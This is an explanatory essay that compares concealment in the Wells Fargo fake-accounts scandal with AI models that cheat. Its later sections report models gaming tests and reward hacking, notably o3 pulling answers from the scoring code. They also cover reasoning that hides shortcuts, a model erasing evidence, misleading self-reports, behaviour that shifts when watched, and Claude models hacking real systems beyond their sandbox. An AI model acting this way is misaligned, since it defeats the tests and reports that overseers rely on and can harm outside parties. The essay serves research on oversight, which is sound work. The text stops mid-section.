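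In September 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, complained to Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, about unrealistic goals. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line". Tolstedt may simply have disliked colleagues going around her, but her instruction kept a well-informed critic away from the person responsible for assessing risk.

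The following month Matthew Raphaelson, who set the goals under Tolstedt, wrote to Loughlin that setting them was a "balancing act". He said he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's remark that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating". Raphaelson seems to have accepted some cheating as a consequence of higher sales and to have believed the bank could keep it within limits.

### Seven hundred complaints

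The bank's main regulator, the OCC, had also seen the pattern. Its internal review, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examined why the agency had not acted sooner. Since at least early 2010, OCC examiners had received the same regular reports as the bank's board, in which gaming was the largest category of EthicsLine cases and dismissals.

On 13 January 2010, examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. She replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank investigated and dealt with. She also said the bank capped branch bonuses at 10% to 20% of cash pay.

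The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners investigated further. A good reporting culture explains why employees speak up, but if the complaints were valid, as she said, employees also had a great deal of gaming to report. The cap on bonuses did not address the fear of dismissal that the bank's investigators had identified six years earlier.

By September 2010 the examiners attributed the complaints to the pressure to cross-sell, and noted that they knew of no assessment of the risks of aiming for eight products per household. They planned a 66-day review of employees' pay for 2011, but replaced it with a 20-day look at the bank's own audits and reached no conclusion about pay. In January 2014, after the Los Angeles Times published its articles, the OCC told the bank that a "high-level" review had found nothing in the bonus scheme to encourage aggressive selling, although the examiners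 had not tested any of the allegations.

From 2012 to 2016 the examiners also received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices, and the agency had no documents on file for eight of them. The examiners failed to act on a pattern they could see, even though they had no sales to protect. This makes it more believable that some executives also failed to act without meaning to hide anything.

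### Two managers who reported their own staff

In September 2011 Claudia Ponce de Leon, who managed a branch in Pomona, near Los Angeles, called the EthicsLine about a banker she supervised. American Banker's *Feds may order Wells Fargo to rehire a second whistleblower* reported that the banker's new account forms gave the address of a county government building, telephone numbers that did not work, and the same email addresses for unrelated customers. She had spotted signs that someone was making customers hard to reach two years before the bank's monitoring staff noticed unusual changes to telephone numbers in the Los Angeles area.

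The bank dismissed her 21 days after the call. It said she had drunk too much at a lunch with a banker she supervised and had a long history of unprofessional conduct. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles whistleblower complaints for the Labor Department, found that the evidence did not support these claims. The bank had given her 20 pages of commendations over six years, the last of them six months before it dismissed her. She worked at Nordstrom for nine months at $9.80 an hour before joining another bank.

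In July 2017 OSHA (2017) ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate her and pay $577,500. The agency found that her reports about at least three bankers were at least a contributing factor in her dismissal, which is a lower standard than showing they were the main reason. The bank appealed, but the two sides settled in January 2018 (ThinkAdvisor, 2018), so there was no public ruling on the bank's version of events. The terms are confidential, according to American Banker's *Wells ends fight with whistleblower in fake accounts scandal*.

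The second manager, whom the Labor Department has not named, worked in wealth management in Los Angeles. He told his superiors and the ethics hotline that he suspected two bankers he supervised of fraud. The Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* describes his earlier appraisals as positive. In 2010 the bank gave him 90 days to find another position at the bank, and he lost his job. In April 2017 OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million. The bank planned to ask for a full hearing, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017). The dispute was still open in January 2018.

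Both managers reported people whose sales improved the managers' own results, so they probably didn't do it for personal gain. The bank's treatment of them fits badly with Tolstedt's claim that the culture encouraged valid complaints. But two cases don't show how the bank usually treated people who complained.

The Independent Directors had not found a pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but their review was unfinished. Their lawyers had examined ten files that seemed relevant from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases. They asked 11 former employees for interviews, and three agreed. The files alone could easily mislead them, because a manager who wants to remove a whistleblower will usually record some other reason. OSHA reached a different view of Ponce de Leon's dismissal by checking the bank's stated reason against the rest of her record.

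### Investigating only the extreme cases

After the Los Angeles Times articles in late 2013, some executives worried about how many people the bank was firing. Hope Hardison, the human resources director, thought it was dismissing people without looking for the cause. Patricia Callahan, the chief administrative officer, also worried about publicity. In November 2013 she wrote that the bank was trying to limit further dismissals, "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national". The Community Bank paused its active search for gaming until early 2014, officially to study the cause.

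When the division searched again, it looked only at the most extreme cases. According to the Justice Department's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*, as of July 2014 the division investigated between 0.01% and 0.05% of the employees whose activity raised a red flag. For a hypothetical 20,000 flagged employees, that would be between two and ten people.

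An inquiry that began in Los Angeles in 2013 and later covered the whole branch network used a threshold of 50 changed telephone numbers per employee in three months, so it would have missed an employee who falsified 40. Some threshold was reasonable, because customers do change their numbers and the bank had a limited number of investigators. But it made the number of cases found a very poor guide to the total.

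In February 2015 the bank's risk managers lowered their rating of sales practices from "high" to "medium" in a report to the board, because they believed the situation was improving. Dismissals and resignations over gaming had risen slightly, from 1,229 in 2013 to 1,293 in 2014, but more new accounts were receiving deposits, which was evidence of progress. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) nevertheless concluded that the record did not show a fall in misconduct between 2013 and 2016.

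### The figure of 230

The bank's investigators had the full number of dismissals all along, but it reached other people at different times and in different forms.

| Date | Who heard | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Human resources director | 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011, and 1,142 in 2012 |
| November 2013 | Stumpf, Tolstedt and other leaders | About 1% of the division's staff a year |
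| April 2014 | Executives on the bank's risk management committee | About 1,000 in 2013 |
| May 2015 | The board's risk committee | 230 dismissals from one inquiry |
| May 2016 | The board's audit committee | 1,327 in 2014, and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | The whole board, and the public | About 5,300 since January 2011 |

The figure of 230 came from the inquiry with the threshold of 50 telephone numbers. On 4 May 2015 the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, and the chair of the board's risk committee, Enrique Hernandez, asked for a full presentation. Stumpf read a draft and said it should include the number and percentage of employees dismissed. A revised draft gave the percentage as about 1% of branch staff a year. A lawyer asked what this was based on, and somebody deleted it during a conference call.

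None of the participants the Independent Directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why the percentage was left out. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's chief risk officer, argued that it was unreliable and that Tolstedt supported her. The head of investigations had defended his data and supplied the exact totals for 2013 and 2014. If Russ Anderson and Tolstedt sincerely doubted the percentage, they could have given the committee those totals with a caveat.

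On 19 May executives told the risk committee that the cause was deliberate misconduct by employees, not the goals or the bonuses. They gave the figure of 230 but not the total for 2013 and 2014, which was 2,522 dismissals and resignations. Several directors left believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people for gaming, mostly in Southern California.

### How Stumpf read one per cent

Stumpf had known the larger figure since November 2013 and took it to mean that 99% of employees were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that a similar figure was so low. He suggested that the bank's staff were more ethical than the general population, though he admitted he had no data. But Loughlin and Hardison were alarmed when they heard in April 2014 that about 1,000 people had lost their jobs.

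No one could tell from the number alone who was right. The bank would dismiss 1% of its employees in a year if 1% gamed their sales and it caught all of them, or if 5% did and it caught a fifth of them.

There is good evidence that Stumpf believed his own interpretation. In a private email to a colleague on 17 May 2015, he wrote, "right will win and we are right", and said the problem was not systemic. He was working on the board presentation with Tolstedt that same weekend, and it may be the source of his claim that two thirds of those dismissed had only been changing telephone numbers. The presentation gave a figure of 70%, but only for the 230 people caught in one inquiry, and he seems to have applied it to everyone the bank had dismissed. He had also asked for the dismissal figures to go to the board, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal them.

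Even if he was sincere about the scale of the problem, he seems to have understood that the sales count was not the goal. In June 2015 he discussed by email how bonuses based only on sales numbers could lead people to cheat, and that summer he challenged Tolstedt to try running the branches without sales goals. He also passed on many complaints from customers and employees without following up, and colleagues thought he disliked hearing bad news. Like Beverly Hall in Atlanta, he may have avoided learning things that would have forced him to act.

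In testimony cited by the OCC, other executives later gave different dates for when they understood that the problem was systemic: Hardison and Callahan said 2013, Loughlin said the first half of 2015, and another risk executive said September 2016. Hindsight may have affected some of these answers. In February 2015, Hardison and Loughlin advised a board committee that the Community Bank had dealt with the matter appropriately and that nobody's pay needed to be cut.

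### Tolstedt's conviction

Tolstedt is the only Wells Fargo executive whom prosecutors charged over the scandal. In March 2023 she agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The charge concerned the memorandum for the May 2015 meeting, which she knew would also go to the OCC. She admitted that, to make the problem look smaller, she left out how many people had lost their jobs or resigned and how few of the people it flagged the division investigated.

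According to the Justice Department's account of the plea agreement, Tolstedt knew about gaming by 2004. Over time she learned that dismissals were rising, that the sales goals were partly responsible and that the figures probably understated the problem. She therefore knew that gaming was not limited to a few isolated incidents. This does not establish that she wanted employees to open false accounts, and she was not convicted of that.

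Her side of the story is harder to reconstruct because, on her lawyers' advice, she did not speak to the Independent Directors' investigators. Their account of her relies heavily on colleagues, some of whom had their own conduct to defend. The investigators still concluded that she and Russ Anderson had probably withheld information so they could fix the problem in their own way, rather than to encourage wrongdoing.

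She could also point to changes her division had made. It lowered its goals in 2013 and 2014, improved its monitoring and introduced a report card on sales quality. In 2012 the bank's auditors had judged that the bonus plans adequately balanced sales against service and quality, although they had read the plans without interviewing any bankers. In December 2014 Loughlin, whose job was to challenge her, told Hernandez that there was a "good story" to tell about her changes.

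Her emails are the strongest evidence that she did not sincerely believe individuals were to blame. In May 2014 she told senior executives that one reason for lowering the goals was that it "encourages the right behaviors". A year later she took part in a presentation whose message was that the goals were not the cause of the misconduct. She may have thought the earlier changes had solved the problem, but the presentation also covered 2013 and 2014, when the higher goals were still in force or had only recently changed.

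At Tolstedt's sentencing in September 2023, Judge Josephine Staton noted that the OCC seemed to have had the missing information from other sources. Tolstedt was still guilty, because the crime depends on the intent to obstruct. The omission is also just as strong as evidence of her state of mind, because what matters is what she thought the regulator would do with the figures. Staton thought it highly likely that Tolstedt had wanted to protect her well-paid job. This is a more selfish motive than the one the directors suggested, and she may well have had both.

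Prosecutors asked for Tolstedt to spend a year in prison. Staton gave her three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and said it would be unacceptable for one defendant to "bear the weight of this entire scandal". Tolstedt apologised and said accountability had rested on her shoulders. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reported that her lawyers argued she had suffered enough by losing her job, friends and reputation.

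### Russ Anderson and the regulators

When colleagues asked Russ Anderson to describe the current state of the problem in a presentation for an internal committee, she wrote, "I'd rather we did that verbally", because regulators would be able to read the slides. In Atlanta, according to Jackie Boyce, an official had similarly objected to written notes because the public could ask to see them.

She also told OCC examiners in 2015 that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals". Two witnesses told the Independent Directors' lawyers that human resources staff had given an instruction to that effect in about 2013 or 2014, so she may have been describing the official rule. The OCC found her statement false.

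At her hearing, Russ Anderson accepted that misconduct had occurred but said it was confined to "hotspots". But she had attended weekly meetings about gaming cases and received regular reports from several parts of the country. In November 2013 the head of investigations had asked her in an email whether they really needed a monthly report "to tell us we have a systemic issue". The acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, did not believe her. He found that she knew the problem was systemic, and said she should have known even if she did not.

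She still rejects this. In an interview for American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she pointed out that 5,300 dismissals over five years in 6,000 branches is less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, but the figure has the same weakness as Stumpf's one per cent, and her own division had helped keep the number of dismissals down.

### The board's report on itself

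The directors were investigating a failure that had happened under their own supervision. The four who oversaw the inquiry included Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, who had been the board's lead independent director. Critics could argue that their report was harder on managers than on the board.

This criticism is strongest for the years before 2014. The OCC found that from 2005 the board regularly received reports showing gaming as the largest source of EthicsLine cases and dismissals. The Independent Directors acknowledged that the audit committee's papers mentioned gaming in most quarters, but stressed that managers had not marked it as a noteworthy risk. The papers were up to 150 pages long and grouped gaming with matters such as embezzlement. The directors called the lack of emphasis "not surprising" because gaming had no material effect on the bank's financial statements. That explains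 why managers did not highlight gaming, but directors who read the reports could still have asked why it was the largest source of cases.

They wrote that the board should have centralised risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. They did not list its failure to ask about the complaints. They also stressed that the board first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements of September 2016. The board did first learn the total then, but in May the audit committee had received figures for 2014 and 2015, which added up to 2,287 dismissals.

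After May 2015 the directors had a better excuse, because managers had not supplied the total that the risk committee had expressly requested. But the committee knew this. In February 2016, when Hernandez already believed that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board, another committee accepted Stumpf's advice to treat her pay like that of other senior executives.

The report was candid enough to publish damaging emails, and the Department of Justice gave the bank credit for the inquiry when agreeing to defer prosecution. By then eight of the 13 independent directors had joined the board since 2016.

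### Penalties and appeals

The bank abolished its product sales goals on 1 October 2016, three weeks after agreeing to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and Los Angeles. Later settlements included $575 million for the states. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion, $500 million of it for investors, according to the FDIC OIG, a federal watchdog. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it met the terms of a three-year agreement.

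In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance, a restriction that Treasury & Risk (2020) called unprecedented. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay. Stumpf lost about $69 million and Tolstedt about $66 million. The board also dismissed Tolstedt, Russ Anderson, Raphaelson and two regional leaders for cause. Stumpf later paid the OCC $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking, while Loughlin paid $1.25 million.

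In January 2020 the OCC charged five other executives. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges Against Five Former Senior Wells Fargo Bank* lists the penalties first sought, and Banking Dive reported the fines the OCC imposed on the auditors five years later.

| Executive | Sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the Community Bank | $25 million | None, as she had settled | $17 million and a ban |
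| James Strother, general counsel | $5 million | None, as he had settled | $3.5 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer | $5 million | $10 million and a ban | $0, no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Russ Anderson and the two auditors appealed to federal courts. The auditors settled in April 2025 (OCC, 2025), and Russ Anderson settled later that year, shortly before her appeal was due for oral argument. She can work for a bank again if she shows its president or chief executive the settlement order.

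Her lawyers said the agency had finally understood that its case had no merit. An OCC spokesperson said all the agency's actions were justified. Chris McNeil, the retired administrative judge who had recommended the $10 million penalty, guessed that the agency expected to lose in the appeals courts, which have become less favourable to penalties that agencies impose through their own hearings. If he is right, the small settlements reflect the procedure more than the evidence. The appeals ended without a ruling on whether Hsu was right about what Russ Anderson knew.

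## Language models that take shortcuts without saying so

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a program written by OpenAI's model o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had asked o3 for code that would calculate running totals quickly on a graphics chip. METR's scoring software worked out the correct totals, compared o3's totals with them and timed the code. o3's code searched the scoring software for the correct totals and returned those without doing any adding. It also turned off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the code seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

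Code like this is hard to write by accident, but o3 did not disguise it. In a note inside the program, o3 wrote that the program would return the precomputed answer if it was available, with "no GPU work".

Investigators tried to find out what Wells Fargo's managers knew by questioning them and reading their emails. Researchers can question a language model and read its written reasoning, but they can also rerun it many times from the same point with one detail changed, or look for traces of an idea in its internal activity. These methods can test whether the model had the information that its approach did not serve the user's goal, and whether that information could affect what it did or wrote. This is knowledge only in a limited sense, and the methods do not show whether a model feels guilt.

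### Asking the model about its own work

After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted. This difference makes the ten answers more informative, because a model that had only learned to admit fault when questioned would probably have done so on every task.

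However, o3 was asked the question after it had made the plan. A help desk technician who is asked whether a closed ticket really helped the customer may be thinking about it for the first time. The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the shortcut as unwanted, but weaker evidence that this recognition played any part while it was writing the code.

On a different task, METR also gave o3 one of four instructions beforehand and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Unclear instructions therefore cannot explain much of the cheating. But METR acknowledges that o3 may have treated the tests as puzzles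 in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and that the story about the scientists was probably contrived enough for the model to notice.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could read the whole scoring program. On one task in the second set, it eventually cheated in every run. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, paying more for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

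OpenAI then let METR check whether o3 was as open about shortcuts in its private reasoning as in its code. METR wrote an automated test for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. In the flagged cases, the reasoning described the shortcut much as the output did. This resembles the email in which a Phoenix service chief wrote that the metric had to be met, whatever anyone thought of its value.

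But searching a model's reasoning for mentions of cheating cannot find cheating that the model doesn't mention. To measure how often models use shortcuts without mentioning them, researchers need cases in which they already know that the model used one.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

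They also trained a model in several settings where following a hint earned a high score for a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Nobody had penalised it for mentioning hints, so a model can leave a shortcut unmentioned even without pressure to do so.

A larger study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined the models' reasoning separately from the answers that users see. It covered 12 models that anyone can download and run, and 10,506 answers that misleading hints had swayed.

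| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of swayed answers |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | About 32% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time, compared with about an eighth of the time for someone reading the reasoning. Chen and colleagues used different models, different hints and a different way of judging a mention, so the higher rate here does not show that models have become more open.

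The 55.4% looks like concealment from a particular audience, because the hint appears in the model's working but not in its reply. There could also be an innocent explanation, since answers are usually shorter than the reasoning behind them and leave out many things. But brevity alone should have produced about the same gap for every type of hint, and the gap varied a good deal. It was widest for the hints that the researchers called "unethical" and "consistency", where it exceeded 90% in some models.

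### Google's training accident

The researchers in these experiments measured models' silence about shortcuts but did not set out to cause it. In October 2026, Google described causing it by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google had penalised shortcuts during a training run and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one.

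The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They describe a small run that was not part of any model Google released.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

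The model's solutions suggest that it was taking more shortcuts, even though it wrote much less about them in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it was working.

The last row shows shares of all the shortcuts the model took. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, assuming the 26% rise matches the growth in their number. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. If the total had stayed at 100, the final figures would be 36 unmentioned and 64 mentioned.

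In both versions of this calculation, the number of mentioned shortcuts falls by much less than 61%. The figures are compatible because the 61% is a fall in the number of words, and a model that used to discuss a shortcut at length might now mention it in a single phrase.

Google compared this run with a similar one after it had hidden the reasoning. In the second run, the amount of writing about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from one comparison between small runs. Other researchers had also found in earlier experiments that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can make the cheating harder to see without ending it.

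The accident made the absence of any mention of a shortcut weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose half of all solutions use a shortcut and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions one. At the start of the run, finding no mention of a shortcut would have lowered the probability of one from 50% to 10%. By the end, it would have lowered the probability only to 27%.

Anthropic has made this mistake too, and repeatedly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents could make a model's written reasoning misleading, so that researchers who see bad behaviour wrongly conclude it was unintentional. If a developer uses that model's reasoning to train the next one, the next one may partly inherit the problem. Redwood Research adds that the damage is limited because Anthropic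 does not currently rely much on written reasoning in its safety cases.

### Three explanations for silence

A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it may be hiding it. Alternatively, training may have removed any mention of the shortcut, or the shortcut may never have been a step in the model's reasoning. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the model's situation or examine its internal activity.

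| Explanation | If the model is told nobody will read its words | If training had not penalised the words | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hides the shortcut | It mentions the shortcut more often | It may still be silent | Traces of the shortcut, and perhaps of who might object |
| Training removed the words | Little changes | It mentions the shortcut | Traces of the shortcut without the matching words |
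| The reasoning never contained the step | Little changes | Little changes | Few signs of deliberation about the shortcut |

Google's comparison between runs fits the explanation that training removed the words, which requires no intention to deceive. If a penalty lowers the score of text about shortcuts, the model writes less of it, whether or not anything in the model represents a reader who might object. Claudia Russ Anderson was thinking about regulators reading the slides when she said she would rather describe Wells Fargo's problem verbally, but a model trained like Google's may have no comparable thought.

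The same penalty could also have taught the model to hide its shortcuts, and the published figures do not rule this out. Researchers could test this by telling the trained model that nobody would see its reasoning. If it then discussed its shortcuts again, that would suggest it had been withholding any mention of them.

Evidence of hiding is more convincing when a model acts to prevent discovery than when it only leaves something out. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR found that an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. The case comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for that report. A model's reasoning can also show its motive directly.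 *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists a case in which the model explicitly reasoned about avoiding detection.

A change in behaviour under observation is harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

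Fable 5.2 clearly used the information that someone was testing its behaviour. It may have cheated less because it expected an objection, but it could also have taken the line as a hint about what the task was for. The same doubt applied to the fall in erasures at Atlanta's monitored schools. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 misdescribed its solutions. It claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially affected what the solution did. A false description is stronger evidence of concealment than silence, though models also make honest mistakes about their own code. peralice did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

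Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the safety company Gray Swan had tested leading models on 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Astra's low rate may reflect a real improvement, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would also get a low rate. In one of Gray Swan's examples, a model deleted a large file that another team was using to free up storage space, then finished without filing a report. The missing report is weak evidence of concealment unless the same model normally reports harmless deletions.

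A model may leave an influence out of its written reasoning because the influence was never a step in that reasoning. This explanation is most plausible for simple influences, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B, which can sway a model without any intermediate steps. METR (2025) found that when a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it, the written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Omitting something as elaborate as o3's search for the precomputed totals would therefore be more suspicious than omitting a hint.

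Models sometimes reach an answer through an illogical leap and present the reasoning as sound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models recognise such leaps by giving them their own solutions in a new session and asking them to classify the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled a step clearly illogical in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed such an error, while a weaker model, Qwen 72B, did so in 3 of 10. The researchers took this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors.

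Claude's result is less impressive than it looks because the model also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, or 71%. The likelihood ratio, the measure used for human concealment, is therefore only 100/71, or 1.4. Like o3's ten answers, the test shows what a model can recognise when asked to look, which may be more than it noticed while working.

Newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequence of written steps, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). OpenAI has warned that models' reasoning about how people test and oversee them may not stay readable as training continues.

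### Reckless but open: the Claude break-ins

A model may also describe its actions openly but give a mistaken or insincere reason why they are acceptable. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text by hacking a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open to them.

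In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and waited for the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that test new software. One firm's machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

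Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases. Mythos 5 kept writing about what it was doing, and its reasoning repeatedly described the internet it was using as a simulation. Anthropic therefore reported in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have made a similar mistake, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

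Mythos 5's openness is good evidence that it was not trying to hide its actions, but much weaker evidence that it sincerely held the belief that excused them. Anthropic therefore tested in several ways whether the belief was sincere.

Researchers took each result that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the exercise. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had clearly judged a result this way in its reasoning only three times, or 1%. In one case it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about a website's defences against bots, but one step later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Some of the gap was reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. But a careful investigator would have started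 to doubt that instruction as the evidence grew.

The researchers also interrupted replays of the exercise at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to upload the software, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was near zero. This resembles the apparent drift of Bentley's chess players from knowing distortion into sincere belief, but only in part. The test software twice condensed the model's working history to save space, and after the second time the figure rose again to about 40%. The model's answers seem to have depended heavily on the text available to it.

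The most direct test for hiding was to change the stated audience. When the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when talking to people, but calls the effect small. Nearly three quarters of the private answers still did not acknowledge possible harm, so if the model knew of it, it either left it out of its private notes too or did not use what it knew.

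Changing the evidence affected what the model wrote more than what it did. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. Only telling the model explicitly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. If the model had recognized all along that the target was real and gone ahead regardless, the explicit statement probably would not have stopped it. The results fit better with a model that avoided settling the question for as long as it could, much as Beverly Hall seems to have done in Atlanta.

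The model was also less likely to stop if it had kept working after a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

Anthropic then looked at the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates patterns inside the model into ordinary sentences. During the exercise, 234 of the model's actions explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's translation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Such evidence could distinguish a thought the model never had from one it had but didn't write down. But the translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the tool's findings as only weakly suggestive. Their weight depends on how often the tool would produce "real"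 when a model correctly believes it is in a simulation.

A second case, involving an unnamed research model, allows the same kind of comparison. When researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it usually said it would not, then continued anyway. In 10 of 210 such responses, the tool showed stable signs that the model was rationalising. It showed no reliable sign of this in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The contrast supports the idea that the tool detects something, but the stable signs appeared in under 5% of the responses where the model continued.

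In other ways this model behaved more honestly than Mythos 5. It ran experiments to find out whether the internet it was using was real, though it drew the wrong conclusion, and it later stopped attacking one system when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it always conceded this at least partly. It may have stopped the attack by luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, each up to ten actions long. But when researchers added an option to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always took that option within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. So part of the problem in the real exercise was that it had no acceptable way to give up.

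Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption, which was reckless. But it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so its belief that it had permission was probably sincere.

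## Training models to report their own shortcuts

AI agents that cheat often recognise the problem in their reasoning but leave it out of their report to the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents built on five models cheated on a test. In 454 of them (97%), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification it was supposed to follow. In 163 (35%), the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Only 259 of the agents' reports (55%) disclosed the conflict at least partly, and some of those mentioned the odd behaviour without saying that it broke the specification. So in at least 195 episodes, the agent recognised the conflict and did not tell the user.

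In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training models to report their own shortcuts. They ask the model for a second report, which they call a confession, and reward that report only for honesty.

### OpenAI's method

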